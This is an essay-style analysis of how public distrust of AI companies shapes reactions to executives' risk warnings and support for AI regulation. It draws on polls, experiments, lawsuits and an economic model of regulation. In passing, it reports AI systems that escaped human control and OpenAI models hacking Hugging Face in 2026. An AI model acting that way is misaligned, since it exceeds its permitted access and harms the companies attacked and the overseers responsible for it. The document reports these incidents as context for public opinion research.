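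No one in these cases measured the same people's trust before and after. People may have kept using Facebook heavily without regaining trust in it, and angry posts about OpenAI don't show whether trust fell among the hundreds of millions who posted nothing.

A better study would start from a complete list of changes, such as every major update to Facebook over ten years. Researchers who did not know how users had reacted could read documents written before each launch and judge whether the designers had misunderstood the people affected. They could then compare how often users protested after changes based on a misunderstanding and after the other changes. Facebook would have to share these documents, and it might hesitate to publicize its mistakes about users when the public already has little trust in it.

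## How distrust affects the way AI risk warnings are received

The leaders of several AI companies warn in public that their own technology could do enormous harm. In May 2023, chief executives joined leading scientists in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Polls suggest that many Americans share the worry but do not trust the companies to deal with the danger.

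Distrust and warnings could be connected in three ways, each of which predicts something different:

- People who distrust AI companies may dismiss the warnings as advertising for a powerful product, or as a bid for rules that would hurt smaller rivals. The most distrustful people should then be the least worried, and an academic's warning should be more convincing than an executive's.
- People may believe the warnings because the speaker seems to be admitting something against his own interest, like a car maker who says that its brakes might fail. An executive should then be at least as convincing as an academic, and distrustful people should be as worried as anyone else.
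- The warnings may create the distrust. Trust in AI companies should then fall after prominent warnings, and people should fear most what the leaders warn about.

More than one of these could be true, even of the same person. Someone might take Sam Altman's talk of superhuman AI as a sales pitch and still believe him when he says it will eliminate jobs.

### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

In August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly denied that warnings had turned people against AI. He was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Baker accused Amodei of fuelling the public's negative view of AI. Baker thought this had encouraged opposition to data centres and could cause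 the United States to lose its lead in the technology, and he wanted Amodei to present AI more positively.

Amodei agreed that the public's view was negative and that this was a big problem, but he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He thought the industry would have to keep its promises to win them back, for example by actually curing cancer, and that cheerful advertising would not work. He considered the industry's failure to keep its promises the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own.

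Until then, Amodei said, he would keep talking honestly about the risks. He argued that this was no worse for public trust than ignoring them and might be better (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

His diagnosis is a version of the motive complaint, because the people he describes think that the industry is out to exploit them.

He may be too gloomy in writing that most people consider the promise to cure cancer deceptive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of American adults expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and only 16% expect a negative one. Curing diseases was also the most popular hope in Anthropic's Public Record survey, where 48% put it among their top three. People could still doubt that AI companies deserve the credit, or that patients will be able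 to afford the cure.

### The critics' case

Some critics object that the warnings frighten people. Wilkins' *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much* quotes a January interview in which Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage. (A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) He called the situation "extremely hurtful". Two months later Sacks, who was still in the White House, said that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports.

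Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, adds an argument from marketing. Airlines learned to keep safety out of their advertisements because the word makes people think of crashes. By the 1930s they avoided even pictures of mountains or night flying. Pan Am nevertheless advertised its security in the 1980s, and then a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988. Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had taken it for satire.

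The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks. An airline can stay silent about safety partly because passengers know that inspectors check the planes. If Anthropic stopped mentioning danger, people would still see news reports of AI systems hacking into companies. And the bomb surely did more than the advertisements to destroy confidence in Pan Am.

The other objection is that the warnings are self-serving. Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with, which Sacks calls regulatory capture. He said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending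 on training.

Those exemptions are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but they are less reassuring about its intentions towards larger competitors. In *Dario takes it on the chin*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, describes how much of the industry supported open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, while Amodei explained his reluctance. Amodei's statement also called for stopping companies from training their models on the outputs of competitors' models. Marcus allows that Amodei may mean well but says that his arguments "frequently appear self-serving".

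Amodei could honestly believe in a rule that also helps Anthropic, so his sincerity does not settle the matter. Such a rule is not necessarily bad. Kahn points out that large restaurant chains can probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Warnings might also help companies raise money. Axios explains that describing AI as immensely powerful suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors even if it alarms consumers. Anthropic had raised $30 billion a month earlier. But Ma notes that Amodei and Altman softened their predictions about jobs as their companies prepared to go public. If the warnings were mainly meant to attract investors, they should have become stronger. Still, the change suggests that business needs affect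 what executives say, so there is reason to be as sceptical of their reassurances as of their warnings.

### Whether the warnings caused the distrust

The timing suggests that warnings are not the main cause of distrust. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years after the 2023 statement about extinction, then cooled in 2026. Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in AI companies was the same in February 2026 as in August 2024, although executives had issued many warnings in between.

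A comparison with social media also counts against the idea that the public dislikes AI because its makers warn about it. Mark Zuckerberg never told Americans that Facebook might wipe out humanity, yet in YouGov's 2024 survey they thought slightly worse of the social media industry than of AI.

It is especially hard to blame Amodei for turning the country against AI, since most Americans surveyed by Morning Consult had no opinion of his company, Anthropic. Some of them may have heard a frightening prediction of his without remembering who made it, but Anthropic's reputation can hardly be the cause.

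Baker's argument was more specific. He thought that warnings had made people negative about AI, and that this had led them to oppose data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of the same people in early 2026 and again that summer, so it could measure how individuals changed. The overall results were:

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the United States to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% |
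| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% |

Opposition to data centres rose by about 12 points, while the overall view of AI improved slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. A growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the increase in opposition. Local worries about water and electricity are a likelier cause, though warnings from earlier years could have made people more willing to object.

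The best recent evidence for Baker's view is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, eight days after Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans in the poll said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. But a three-point rise could easily be sampling error, and people had also been reading about AI systems that escaped human control. The poll cannot separate the effect of those reports from the effect of Amodei's essay.

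These polls are mostly about AI, not the companies. A warning could make people more afraid of the technology without making them think worse of whoever gave it.

### What people fear most

In the Public Record, YouGov asked people which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them, and how much. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried. The most common fears were losing jobs (64%), becoming unable to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). The end of the world was not among the top three, though one would expect it to rank high if the warnings that Huang complains about had shaped public opinion.

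People were also more likely to worry about criminals, terrorists and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Every other harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people but not a majority, so between a quarter and a half must have feared that AI would go rogue. That fear is common, but it isn't the main reason Americans are uneasy.

Anthropic points out that the top fears about AI are older than AI. Factory machines had already taken jobs, smartphones had made people dependent, and social media had spread false stories. People may therefore be judging AI by what earlier technologies did to them. This is close to Amodei's claim that AI is the latest episode in a long history of distrust.

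Company leaders do warn about job loss, however, so their predictions may have contributed to this fear, which is the most common one. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people who had not gone beyond high school. Anthropic attributes this to AI already being able to do more of the work of highly educated people. These people may also read more interviews in which leaders such as Dario Amodei predict job losses.

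The fear of dependency does not seem to come mainly from personal experience. Only about a fifth of those who worried about it said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Some may fear that other people will become dependent, as a mother who never uses ChatGPT might if her son uses it for homework.

YouGov asked these questions in late 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That month, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The questions probably explain part of the difference from the Public Record, since a person asked directly about human survival is more likely to express concern than one picking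 from a list of 20 harms. The order of concerns seems to have changed less than the percentages. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were still much more worried about people using AI to hurt others.

### Experiments with alarming messages

Some critics suspect that talk of extinction serves AI companies by drawing attention away from harm they are already doing, such as biased decisions or deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts readers in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

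One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated what AI was capable of doing, how likely it was to do it and how serious the results would be.

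Headlines about a threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not make people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points.

One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. All the groups thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

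Talk of extinction might still distract policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes from some of this evidence that attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This does not entirely rule out distraction, because attention might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

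These experiments are also the best available evidence on how much warnings frighten people. Reading five alarming headlines moved the average rating by about a quarter of a point. Hundreds of headlines over several years could have a larger effect, but a single interview with an executive probably has very little. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings toward AI and support for regulating it, but not trust in AI companies, so their work cannot show whether warnings damage the reputation of the companies that issue them.

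Warnings about extinction may have little effect for reasons unrelated to trust. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is and can't connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the researchers recommend talking about closer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone may dismiss a warning from OpenAI even if she trusts the company, because she finds extinction harder to imagine than losing her job.

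Longer, more detailed arguments may be more persuasive. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The median estimate after the talk was 70%.

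That figure is weak evidence about the public, since people who attend such a talk are unusually interested and there was no comparison group. Nate Soares also co-wrote the book, so he was measuring the effect of his own argument. But he works at a research institute and has no AI product to sell, which may be partly why newcomers found him convincing.

### Who gives the warning

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attributes the same AI risk warning to an executive, an academic and an official. Such an experiment would be the most direct way to tell whether people discount a warning when it comes from a company. Americans say they trust independent experts far more than AI companies with decisions about AI, but this does not show whose warnings they would believe. People may trust a professor to make fair rules and still think that Sam Altman knows more about what OpenAI's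 models can do.

Researchers could run an inexpensive experiment in which people read the same paragraph about the danger of losing control of AI, signed by either Altman, a computer science professor or a government scientist. They could ask readers how worried they were and what they thought the signer stood to gain. If the warning worked less well under Altman's name, mainly among people who thought he would profit from it, this would be good evidence that people dismiss company warnings as self-serving. In another version, Altman could ask for something against his company's interests, such as a halt to its training, to test whether people would then find him more believable.

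Pollsters do not seem to have asked people why they think executives warn about AI risk. They ask whether people trust Altman, but not whether those who don't think he is lying, trying to sell something, or honest but in charge of something he cannot control.

Most comparisons between groups offer indirect evidence against the idea that distrust leads people to dismiss the danger, because the more distrustful group is also more worried. Democrats have less confidence in AI companies than Republicans do, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. Young adults trust businesses less on AI than other Americans do, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47% of those under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

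This does not show that the distrustful believe the companies' warnings. They may worry because they distrust the people building AI, and would worry even if no executive had warned them. The questions were also about AI's speed and general effects, so some of these people could be worried about jobs and still regard extinction warnings as marketing.

The link between party and views of AI's danger may also be fairly new. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see a threat, by 70% to 60% (Fortune, 2023). Views of the danger, like confidence in the companies, may partly depend on who is in power.

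### Two lawsuits that quote the companies' leaders

In late 2026, two groups of plaintiffs used statements by AI company leaders about the technology's dangers as evidence against those companies. Subscribers accused the companies in September of agreeing to slow down, and nonprofits tried in November to make them stop.

The September case began with Amodei's essay. He recognised that competitors who agree to hold back can break antitrust law, and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him the day he published it. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

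Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they argue the public exchange was itself an illegal agreement, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

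In November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued the same companies and Meta in San Francisco to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own acknowledgments that the technology might one day destroy humanity. Amodei had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Musk had told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

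The nonprofits are suing on more ordinary legal grounds than their fears about AI might suggest. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they accuse the companies of unfair business practices that create a public nuisance. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harms.

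A company whose leader warns of catastrophe and proposes a joint slowdown could therefore face one lawsuit for slowing down jointly and another for carrying on. It could avoid both by stopping alone, but it would then probably fall behind its rivals, which is the pressure the employees described in July.

The lawsuits also give people more reason to think an executive means a warning, since it could be used against him in a complaint. But executives may react by saying less, and the public would then lose warnings from the people who know most about the newest models.

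Companies don't persuade everyone when they appear to act against their own interests. President Trump asked why industry leaders would call for regulation that, in his view, would bankrupt them, and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. He took the cost to the companies as a sign that they were hiding something. Senator Josh Hawley refused to consider an antitrust exemption because he thought such powerful companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

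### Believing a warning and trusting the company to act

Both groups of plaintiffs agree with Amodei about the threat from AI but refuse to leave it to him, which is a consistent position. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private, self-serving agreements, and the nonprofits used almost the same phrase in their complaint. Lawyers choose quotations that help their case, so these statements are not evidence of what the public thinks.

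People can believe an executive's account of what AI might do without trusting him to prevent the harm. This also fits the model of Mayer and colleagues. People can believe the account because of his ability, since he has seen models that they have not, but whether they trust him to prevent the harm depends more on his benevolence and integrity. If the manager of a chemical plant says that a tank may explode, the neighbours will probably believe him. They may still want the fire brigade to decide when to shut the plant, particularly if shutting it would cost the manager his bonus.

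Many Americans seem to take this view of AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, which combines a belief in the danger with doubt about the companies' efforts. Separate polls give a rougher check. If 73% are concerned about human survival, as Quinnipiac found, and 59% have little or no confidence in AI companies, as Pew found, the smallest possible overlap is:

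73 + 59 − 100 = 32%

At least about a third of Americans are both worried about human survival and have little or no confidence in the companies, and the true share is probably larger. The figure is approximate because the two polls were seven months apart and used different samples.

For these people, a more convincing warning would not make the company more trustworthy. A cure for cancer might not either, because it would prove that Anthropic can do something wonderful with AI, but not that the company would give up a profitable model because it was dangerous. Better evidence would be a company stopping and losing money as a result. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and described the pause publicly in August. The Reuters/Ipsos poll a month later did not include a question about whether people had heard of it.

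## How distrust affects support for AI regulation

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want the government to regulate those companies, but many of them also distrust the government, which makes their support less certain.

### Why people want rules from officials they distrust

Economists have met the same puzzle in other industries, because people in countries with corrupt governments often want more government control of business. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, explain this with a model of a society in which some people are honest and others are not:

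1. Anyone can start a business. An honest business harms nobody. A dishonest one harms everybody, for instance by polluting a river, and the harm is greater than the value of what it produces.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which businesses are honest.
3. People vote on whether a business should need an official's permission to open.
4. The officials come from the same population as the business owners, so they are just as likely to be dishonest. An honest official refuses every applicant, because any of them might be dangerous. A dishonest official sells permission for a bribe.
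5. Honest owners refuse to pay. A harmful business therefore opens only if a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official and the business is worth more than the bribe.

Suppose that businesses produce anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, that a dishonest business does harm worth 2, and that half the population is dishonest. Without regulation every business opens, and the result for society is:

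0.5 − (0.5 × 2) = −0.5

With regulation, a quarter of would-be owners are dishonest people who meet a dishonest official (0.5 × 0.5). Officials make the most money by charging a bribe of 0.5, which half of these owners can afford. The businesses that open produce 0.75 on average:

0.25 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 2) = −0.16

Regulation leaves this society better off even though half of its officials take bribes. The same calculation for other levels of dishonesty gives:

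| Share of people who are dishonest | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

With these numbers, regulation is worth having only when more than about 27% of people are dishonest, because below that level it mostly stops honest businesses. In the two dishonest societies, the total is still negative with regulation, so people there would want even more control than they have.

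The officials in this model are no better than the businesses. Regulation still helps because a harmful business has to get past two people instead of one, so voters can reasonably support it without trusting the government more than they trust companies.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on up to 57 countries. Distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it took to open a business. The relationship did not hold among the poorer countries.

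They also analyzed individual responses to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. People with no confidence at all in major companies were more supportive of the government taking more responsibility, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Having no confidence in civil servants made no significant difference. The effect of distrusting companies is small, and the alternative in the question was people providing for themselves, so the question measures attitudes to welfare at least as much as attitudes to regulation.

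In a survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were 7.8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one. People who distrusted their government were also 3.2 points more likely to prefer a planned economy, even though it would give that government more power. Aghion and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation, but not proof of it.

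Someone may think that OpenAI could release a dangerous model and that an official could approve it without careful checks, and still want a law requiring a licence. A dangerous model would then have to get past the official as well as the company's own staff.

AI fits the model less well in other ways. In the model, dishonest officials approve the businesses that can pay the most, and the richest AI companies tend to build the most powerful systems. A second check also adds little if the company influences the person doing it.

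### Distrust of both companies and government

Many people distrust both the companies that build AI and the government that would regulate them. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British research, found broad support for regulation but little trust in either companies or governments to carry it out effectively on their own.

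In the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Of the same people, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, so at least 26% (67 + 59 − 100) had little or no confidence in either.

The overall change was small because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government on AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. People seem to have judged whoever was in office at least as much as the government's ability to regulate AI.

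Yet in Anthropic's Public Record survey a few months earlier, 71% of Americans wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Support was highest among Democrats, at 79%, compared with 68% among Republicans. If both polls are right, at least half of Democrats wanted the government involved but had little confidence that it would regulate AI effectively (79 + 74 − 100 = 53%). This is what Aghion and colleagues would predict. Some Democrats may also have been thinking of government in general, including future administrations they would like better.

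People who trust the government only when their own party runs it might prefer a regulator that neither party controls. In a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 49% of Americans thought the government should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15% thought the companies should and 35% were unsure. Yet in Morning Consult's poll a month earlier, Americans trusted the government less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Those who favor the government may believe that the decision should be made by people they can vote out.

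Double distrust is even more common in Britain. For *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 on behalf of the research group Diffusion.Au. Asked to choose between two statements, 85% preferred "strong laws to force companies to make AI safe" and 10% preferred trusting companies to innovate responsibly. But 80% did not trust the government's ability to control AI. At least 65% therefore wanted strong laws even though they did not trust the government's ability to control the technology.

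Each of Stone's statements combines several ideas, and people who wanted moderate rules had no other statement to choose, so the 85% probably includes some lukewarm supporters. Other British polls also found large majorities, though they asked slightly different questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents to its survey with the Alan Turing Institute said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. This is not quite the same as supporting new laws, because a person might want laws and still expect to be uncomfortable with AI.

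National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* reports that 88% in the same survey thought it important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. There seems to be little reason to disagree with that, so the figure is weak evidence of how much regulation people want.

### The origin of the 84% figure

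CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* gives the widely reported British finding that 84% of people fear the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when it regulates AI.

The figure comes from a poll of 1,928 UK adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in late 2025. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, describes the result slightly differently, without mentioning partnerships or large companies. Parker writes that 84% were concerned that the government, in regulating AI, would put the technology sector's needs before the public's. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the poll does not show that 84% expect the government to side with the industry.

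The finding still helps to explain double distrust. Only 51% in the same poll said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, so many people who did not express that distrust were still worried about the government's loyalties. Based on his survey and focus groups, Stone similarly thinks people consider the government competent enough to act but fear that the industry has too much influence over political leaders. If he is right, people who distrust the government mainly doubt its motives, and a regulator could address that better by showing independence from the companies than by hiring more engineers.

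### Which rules people prefer

Anthropic asked Americans to choose up to three things that would best ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. The most popular choice was making companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing AI development for the sake of safety (27%).

Liability may appeal to people who distrust both companies and regulators. A regulator has to spot a danger before anything goes wrong, and the company may have won it over by then. A family that can sue does not need a regulator to take its side, though it does need a fair court and enough money for a lawyer. Anthropic did not ask people why they chose liability, and they may just have wanted companies to pay for the damage they do.

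The low figure for watchdogs is compatible with broad support for them, because people can support a proposal without putting it among their top three. When Verasight asked about proposals one at a time, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, 89% supported making companies publish their safety tests, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. Verasight gave respondents no way to say that they were unsure, which probably raised these totals.

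Parker reports similar support in Britain for compulsory safety tests (82%) and for giving the government or regulators power to take harmful tools away from the public (85%).

In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

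People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. For AI at work, they had no clear preference between governments and firms, though Brazilians slightly preferred firms.

People seem to care much more about what a rule is for than about who writes it. This is surprising if distrust of companies is the main reason people want regulation, because someone who thinks companies put profit first should be reluctant to let them write the rules. But the proposals used the term "technology firms", and people may think better of those than of AI companies, as they do in other polls.

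### Whether distrust predicts support for rules

Distrust of AI companies seems to go with wanting to slow AI down, but not clearly with wanting it regulated. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and politics, they found that people who trusted the companies one standard deviation more, a fairly typical difference between two people, scored about 0.4 points lower (0.27 standard deviations) on a seven-point scale of support for slowing AI down.

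The link between trust in companies and support for an AI slowdown halved, to 0.14, once Bullock and colleagues also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was. The link between trust and support for banning advanced AI was weaker to begin with (0.11) and disappeared after the same adjustment. Perceived danger predicted support for both a slowdown (0.49) and a ban (0.59) far better than trust did.

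Distrust may make AI seem more dangerous, which may lead people to want restrictions. That would fit Siegrist's theory that trust affects how people see risks. But fear of AI may also make people distrust whoever is building it. The measure of trust also included a question about whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it. Someone who says no may be worried about the technology and have nothing against the company.

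Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in government were more supportive of slowdowns and bans, but two of the three questions they used to measure this trust were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People who simply said that they trusted governments were less likely to favour a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28, before controlling for other factors). They also tended to trust the companies (a correlation of 0.68). The belief that regulation can work may therefore increase support for it more than trust in government does.

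Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI "requires regulation". Trust in government made no significant difference either. Like Bullock and colleagues, they found that people who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulation.

The two studies took place in different years and mostly different countries, but the different questions they used may be enough to explain why their results differ. A person who trusts Google may be happy to see it regulated, just as people who trust their doctor still want doctors to have licences, but she has less reason to want Google to slow down. Anthropic found the same pattern among Americans who use AI every day at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other people did and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI, but 74% of them wanted the government involved, compared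 with 71% of the public.

The evidence from comparing countries is equally mixed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulation was among the lowest in India, where people trust ChatGPT a great deal, and among the highest in the United States and the United Kingdom, where people trust it much less. But support was also among the highest in China, where people are unusually hopeful about AI.

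All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured people's trust and did not change it. To test for a causal effect, researchers could show some people a true story of an AI company breaking a safety promise, show others a story of a company keeping one, and then ask both groups about liability, licences and a slowdown.

### Attaching a politician's name to a proposal

Verasight ran an experiment on a related question, whether support for a proposal depends on who is behind it. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight told a random half of its 1,690 respondents that this was Sanders's idea and told the other half only that "a Senator" had proposed it.

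Support for the proposal was 69% without his name and 64% with it. That difference could be due to chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 59% to 48%. That drop is more likely to be real, but its size is uncertain because each half of the sample included only a few hundred Republicans.

Republicans who changed their minds when they saw Sanders's name may have reasoned that a plan from someone with his values was unlikely to be good for people like them. Still, nearly half of Republicans supported the left-wing senator's plan to take half of the companies' stock. The proposal is about who gets the money from AI, so a safety rule under his name might get more or less support.

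No participants in this experiment saw the proposal attributed to a company. Attributing it to OpenAI might well reduce support more than attributing it to Sanders did, since Verasight found that 43% of Americans think AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% think they do it mainly to protect the public.

### Why broad support has produced little law

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, people vote and society gets the policy that is best for it. In practice, voters elect politicians, who consider more than what is best for society when they set policy.

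Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Eighteen months later the government had not proposed a bill, and Parker reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" in favour of regulating particular areas where needed. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll appeared a day after the minister had in effect dismissed such a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to agree international principles first.

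The government said it was waiting to regulate AI so that it could first test and understand the technology, and give businesses stability in the meantime. It also hopes that AI will make the economy grow. The public gives less weight to these arguments. In the institute's poll, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. But ministers, unlike the people polled, would immediately face questions about a large investment lost to France and would have to replace the jobs. Parker replies that the lack of rules is holding back the use of AI, because public bodies and companies are nervous about buying systems that nobody has checked.

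In the United States, Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems that show early signs of becoming so, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

This is weak evidence that Congress is ignoring the public, because the bill is only a few months old and goes much further than most people seem to want. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement. Congress's response to a bill requiring outside safety tests, which nearly nine in ten Americans support, would be better evidence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, will be a priority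 in the next Congress.

Distrust of both technology companies and the government may also make it easier for politicians to do nothing. A voter who wants AI regulated but expects the government to do it badly has little reason to reward a candidate for promising a law.

### Whether the support is shallow

Politicians might also hesitate because they suspect that support for regulation is shallow. It is easy to tell a pollster that AI should be safe, and polls suggest that many people have not thought much further than that. In June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, Verasight asked Americans which of the two they trusted to judge it, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

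Support also shrinks as the questions become more specific. Although 71% of Americans told Anthropic that they wanted the government involved in AI, a majority supported more than a minimal role in only two of eight areas, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). When people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had to choose between safety and innovation, they favored safety by a much smaller margin than the 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll would suggest.

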